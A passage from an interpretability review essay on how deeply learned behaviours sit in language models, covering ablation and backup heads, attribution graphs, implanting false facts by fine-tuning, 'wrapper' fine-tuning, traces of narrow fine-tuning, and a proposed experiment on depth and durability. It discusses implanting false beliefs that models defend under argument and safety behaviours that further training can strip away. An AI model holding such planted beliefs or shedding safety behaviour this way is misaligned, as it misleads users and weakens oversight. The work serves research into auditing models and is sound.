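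Ahmad and colleagues' explanation also accounts for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. Setting a component to zero changes its signal by a different amount on each prompt, so the response varies too. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. But the main experiments cover one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose components whose outputs relate to words for truth and falsity, so the results don't show that every backup works this way.

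A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that the model wasn't using a component. It is also poor evidence that a behaviour is broad, unless researchers can show that a separate set of components produces it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* notes that standard searches often find only some of the components when any one of several would be enough to produce the behaviour.

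Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem because they describe the intact model, but for the same reason they leave out dormant backups. The interventions used to check graphs can also prevent compensation. Kamath and colleagues needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect on "Sally" when they froze the attention of the other heads. They suspect that those heads had been compensating when they weren't frozen. Freezing attention during an intervention can therefore make a feature look more necessary than it is.

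### From one prompt to a general mechanism

In their account of *circuit-tracer* and related work, Hanna and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To show that a model shares a mechanism across many prompts, researchers have to compare graphs, and the features in them often don't match.

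The twelve "during" prompts, which had no feature in common, illustrate feature splitting, in which a transcoder divides one general concept into many specific features. Larger transcoders produced more specific features, so a transcoder that captures more of the model's computation may make the model's behaviours appear to share less. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the generalisation they measure as a lower bound.

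When a transcoder splits one mechanism into many features, a general procedure could look like a list of special cases. Addition is a possible example. Haiku's graphs contain "lookup table" features that look like memorised cases, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. But other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a method resembling trigonometry, and Hanna and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures into separate features.

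The lookup features may still reflect something real in the model. A unit that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold can't recognise "the sum is 5" in one step. If its total input exceeds the threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also exceed the threshold for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the total inputs for the second pair of sums add up to the same amount as those for the first. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model therefore needs some intermediate step, as the transcoder does. The graph doesn't show whether the model takes that step case by case.

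Global weights, which describe connections between features across all prompts, would avoid comparing graphs one at a time, but interference between features that never occur together makes them hard to use. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. They corrected each weight V from a source s to a target t using how often the features are active together:

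corrected weight = V · E[a(s) · a(t)] / E[a(t)]

E is an average over many texts, so the fraction is the source's average activation when the target is active, with more weight on texts where the target is more active. If V is 5 but the two features are never active together, the corrected weight is zero. If V is 0.2 and this weighted average is 3, the corrected weight is 0.6.

After the correction, more of the game feature's connections made sense. But the correction can rank a tiny weight highly because two features often occur together. It also hides suppression. If a "known entity" feature always silences the "can't answer" feature, the two are never active together, so their corrected weight is zero however strong the suppression is. The corrected weights also don't include connections that run through attention.

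Restricting the analysis to one kind of problem worked better. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Nobody can list every possible harmful request, so for a behaviour like refusal it is more practical to find a mechanism on one prompt and test it on others. Gupta and colleagues did this by resetting the same eight heads under four kinds of misleading hint.

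### What a failed search is worth

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and their published graphs come from that quarter. They call these cases "existence proofs" and "a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. Even in these cases, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Selecting readable graphs probably favours certain mechanisms too. A graph is readable when a chain of active features leads to a distinctive word, but not when the model makes a decision through attention or suppression. Lindsey and colleagues observe that in many graphs, information moves to the last token position in the early layers, and most of the processing then happens there. This may be how the model usually works, or it may partly reflect which prompts produce readable graphs.

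A simple calculation shows how little one failed search tells us. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a behaviour comes from an integrated mechanism, and that a graph would reveal such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never report one falsely. If the graph reveals nothing, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43%

Ten failures would lower the probability to about 5% if they were independent, but failures on similar prompts are not. If the mechanism works by directing attention, all ten graphs may miss it for the same reason, and the probability would hardly change after the first failure. The 25% figure is also a rough success rate across many kinds of prompt, so the chance of detecting a particular mechanism could be much higher or lower.

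Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, this would justify only a "very modest update" against the possibility that the model is dangerous. Finding nothing would be stronger evidence if the same method had already detected the same kind of mechanism in a comparable model that researchers had deliberately trained to have it.

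## Whether integrated behaviours generalise and resist removal

People usually ask how deep a behaviour goes because they expect a deeply integrated behaviour to carry over to situations that training never covered, and to survive argument, further training and attempts to delete it. To test this, researchers have to measure a behaviour's mechanism and, separately, how well the same behaviour generalises and persists. Most studies have measured only one or the other.

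### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues carried out the fullest study of the outward signs. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time, and tested what the model did with each. Every fact came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
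| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

The last class is a weak test, because the unmodified model already leaned towards many of the false versions.

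The researchers compared three methods of implanting facts. The first was prompting, using the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts written by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model's representation of a subject retrieves a new object. For example, the model retrieves 450°F instead of 350°F as the standard temperature for baking a cake. The third was fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

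The tests of generality were tasks that depended on the implanted fact without mentioning it. A model with the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted and document-trained models both used the implanted facts widely, although less reliably when the facts were egregious, whereas models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

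AlphaEdit's failure is what we would expect if a direct link from a subject to an answer doesn't generalise. But AlphaEdit was designed for simple associations, and the researchers had to cut each long description into many one-sentence claims. These claims often lost context or gave the editor noisy representations. A direct link to a simpler fact might have done better.

To test robustness, the researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, asked them to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against them over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

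Generality and robustness don't always go together. For example, a prompted model could apply a fact to a distantly related problem and still drop it when challenged.

Even document training was unreliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but labelled it false when prompted to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a false claim accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in most of the later scores.

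Belief also fell sharply when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version. However, a search result supporting the false version shifted the unmodified model's belief about as much. The test may therefore measure how readily models accept the text they are given, more than how weak an implanted belief is.

### What the probes add

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true from false general-knowledge statements using the models' activity at layer 35. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, except when the claim was egregious. Since prompted models gave up implanted claims under pressure, passing this probe is not good evidence that a belief is robust.

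A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 more that they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate the false facts from the other 40, testing each probe on a fact it had not seen. The probes detected most of the false facts. But when the facts were implanted by training on documents, the probes missed every false event dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before.

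A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. When the researchers broke one probe down into sparse features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to ordinary, unsurprising content. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages, so the probe may partly have detected the style of the training documents.

The claims that the stricter probes failed to detect came from the more plausible classes, where belief was also more robust. Plausibility could explain both results, so they don't show that the internal representation made the belief robust. The study also didn't use circuit tracing. Its probes and sparse features show what information is present at one layer, but not how the model uses it. A model could apply the false baking temperature through one general representation of baking or through many separate links.

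Two further experiments help separate belief depth from simpler measures. In the first, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. More varied documents hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the generality tests. In the second, they restricted fine-tuning to rank-1 updates, which can change each weight matrix only along a single direction. These updates worked poorly after one pass through the documents but implanted the facts strongly after ten, so a very small change to the weights can greatly affect what a model treats as true.

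### Wrappers over intact capabilities

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) suggests that fine-tuning often leaves the underlying mechanism unchanged and adds a small learned transformation of the existing capability, called a "wrapper". If the capability computes C(x) from an input x, the tuned model computes g(C(x)), where g is the wrapper.

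In the main experiment, a small transformer first learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter *a*. It was then fine-tuned to count *b*, using strings that often contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get these strings right by counting *a* and adding one, but on a string with five *a*s and two *b*s, this shortcut would give 6 instead of 2.

After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons largely restored the model's ability to count *a*s and worsened its performance on the new task. A probe could still read the number of *a*s from the model's internal activity. Jain and colleagues often found wrappers in the later half of a network, so a wrapper closely resembles the late rule from the painkiller example.

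Fine-tuning sometimes had a larger effect. In some of the models, Jain and colleagues had written the counting program directly into the weights, which made the attention patterns easy to read. Those patterns changed when the researchers fine-tuned with a larger learning rate on data without the shortcut. Whether fine-tuning produces a wrapper may therefore depend on how aggressive the training is and whether an existing capability offers an easy solution.

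They also tested language models that write short children's stories. After fine-tuning a model to avoid plot twists, they retrained it to write them. The comparison model had never seen stories with twists in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one version of the fine-tuning:

| Retraining steps | Model tuned to avoid twists | Model pretrained without twists |
|---|---|---|
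| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

Both models started at the same rate, but the one that could once write twists recovered much faster. The percentages are noisy. With another version of the fine-tuning, the share rose to 88% after 30 steps and then fell to 50% after 300.

Quick recovery shows that the old capability survived, but the new behaviour may still have been deeply integrated. In the painkiller example, a model with the role goal would probably still know the maximum dose, and a little retraining might make it state the dose again. Removing a few neurons is better evidence of a wrapper because it locates the added part. Hu and colleagues did much the same when they removed the hesitation features.

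Jain and colleagues warn that developers could remove a safety wrapper by accident when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose. But they retrained their own models on examples of the suppressed behaviour, which is a much more direct way to remove a wrapper. Their models were also small and their tasks mostly artificial, so the results don't show how long a wrapper in a commercial chatbot would last under ordinary further training.

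### Strengthening an existing mechanism

Prakash and colleagues found that training a model on arithmetic also improved its ability to track which objects are in which boxes. This shows how a change to an existing mechanism can affect skills outside the training.

In the base model, some heads in the circuit compute the position of the correct object and pass it on, and others use that position to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues found that the heads did the same jobs after tuning. When they copied the outputs of the fetching heads from an arithmetic-tuned model into the base model, the base model's accuracy rose to the tuned model's level. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also improved accuracy.

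The fetching heads act directly on the logits, but their outputs also depend on any changes that tuning made in earlier layers, so the improvement doesn't necessarily come from an adjustment in the late layers.

Training on arithmetic also improved performance on the boxes task, and the hidden-goal model developed habits it was not trained on. Both results support the idea that shared mechanisms help training generalise. But a shared mechanism is not enough. Vicuna-7B, a version of the same base model tuned on user conversations, also used the original circuit, yet its accuracy on the boxes task rose only from 66% to 67%. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether the improvement from arithmetic training would survive further training.

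### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A behaviour's effects can also be widespread inside a network without being integrated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as implanting a false fact or giving bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and calculated

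δ(j) = average of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

where h(j) is the residual stream halfway through the network at position j, for each of the first five positions. They then translated δ into related tokens and added it to the tuned model's activity to see what the model would write. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding δ produced text resembling the training data, even in response to unrelated requests.

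An AI agent given these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models, after sending each pair no more than five prompts. An agent that could only talk to the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's. This made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse in all three models. In two of them, it made predictions of ordinary text better, as expected if the trace was useful only for the narrow training data. The result on ordinary text was unclear for the third.

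Such a trace could mislead someone who measures sharing by counting the contexts in which a feature is active. A cake feature that is active on every text would look widely shared, even if nothing outside baking uses it. Researchers can avoid this mistake by disabling the feature and checking which behaviours change, as the definition of sharing requires.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, and even one unrelated document for every ten training documents made a clear difference. It also left the false facts less firmly implanted, especially in the smallest Llama model. Slocum and colleagues used mixed data in their main experiments partly to keep the models from mentioning the implanted facts in unrelated answers.

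Ordinary chat tuning, which covers many subjects, left few or no detectable traces. Models with one artificially added behaviour are therefore an imperfect substitute for chatbots. Interpretability methods may find an added behaviour more easily than one learned in normal training.

### Predicting new behaviour from internal measurements

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used language models' internal features to predict whether the models' answers would be correct in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, features that played a causal role in the task gave better predictions than other internal features. This is a reason to measure mechanisms rather than rely on whatever a probe can read. But the researchers did not try to predict which behaviours would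 last.

A depth measure might also predict generalisation without identifying its cause. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of small transformers on tasks that more than one rule could solve. Attention patterns on familiar data predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar data. But ablating these patterns showed that some had been suppressing the rule they predicted.

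Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, measured circuits directly, but in image classifiers. They extracted a circuit for each class of object in each style of picture, such as photographs or cartoons. Their score is

alignment = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

with each comparison made between two styles. Suppose the circuits for dogs and other classes have an average similarity of 0.8 with their own counterparts in another style, and 0.3 with the circuits for different classes. The score is 0.5. A high score means that the classifier recognises each object in much the same way in both styles, without confusing it with other objects.

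Across 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. The correlation was 0.73 when the classifiers were ranked instead by accuracy on held-out pictures in the training styles, so the circuits added useful information. But Banerjee and colleagues measured whether a circuit stays the same across contexts, not whether it is deep, so a direct link could score well if the model used it in every style.

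*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) followed small transformers through training on a task with a shortcut. In the two-layer models, 96% to 100% of the attention heads met the paper's test for a robust circuit when the models began to generalise. By the end of training, the share had fallen to about two thirds, as some models lost their robust circuits. A mechanism that generalises may therefore disappear with further training, even on the same task.

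### An experiment to test depth

No published study of language models appears to have measured how deep a behaviour's circuit is and then tested whether depth predicts generalisation or durability. Researchers could run such an experiment with existing methods.

Researchers would start with one base model and train several dozen copies to give the same warning about painkillers. Some copies would learn from very similar questions, and others from the same number of varied ones. The experiment with synthetic documents suggests that varying the questions could change how widely the behaviour generalises without changing the answers to direct questions. In other copies, only the last few layers would be trained, which would guarantee that the changes are late in the network. All the training data would include unrelated text to limit the traces that Minder and colleagues found.

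The copies would need similar logit leads for "Please" over the alternative, as well as similar wording and rates of warning. If the lead is 6 logits in one copy and 2 in another, further training that reduces both leads by 3 will end the warning only in the second copy, whatever mechanism each one uses.

A separate team, not told how each copy was trained, would then measure location, upstream dependence (with the four-cell test), breadth and sharing. The team would preregister its exact methods and predictions, publishing them before anyone tested the copies further. Otherwise, researchers who knew which copies generalised could choose the layer boundary or pruning threshold that made depth look most predictive.

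The generalisation test would use contexts held out of training, such as questions about electrical wiring, questions in another language, and a request for code to control a pill dispenser. To test durability, the researchers would train every copy further on harmless, non-medical data, such as maths problems, and check at intervals whether the warning survived. Retraining the copies to omit the warning would be a separate test, since a behaviour might survive ordinary training but not a deliberate attempt to remove it.

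The different aspects of depth could have opposite effects on durability. Suppose each learned change has a 90% chance of surviving the further training, independently of the others:

| Mechanism | Chance that the warning survives |
|---|---|
| Needs three learned changes together | 0.9³ = 73% |
| Needs one learned change, like the late rule | 90% |
| Can use any one of three learned changes | 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% |

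Upstream dependence and breadth both count towards integration, but high upstream dependence would make a behaviour fragile, while breadth would make it durable. A rule added at the output stage would therefore outlast a mechanism that needs three changes to work. A single depth score would hide this difference, so researchers should test each measure separately.

Each trained copy would count as one observation, however many prompts the researchers tried on it. They would need about 30 copies to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between depth and durability at the 5% significance level, or about 85 if the correlation were 0.3.

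Depth would also have to predict more than measures that are easier to obtain, such as the logit lead or the variety of the training data. The most convincing test would compare copies of a model trained on the same data that differed only in the random choices made during training. If the behaviour still generalised better or lasted longer in the copies with deeper circuits, differences in the data could not explain it.
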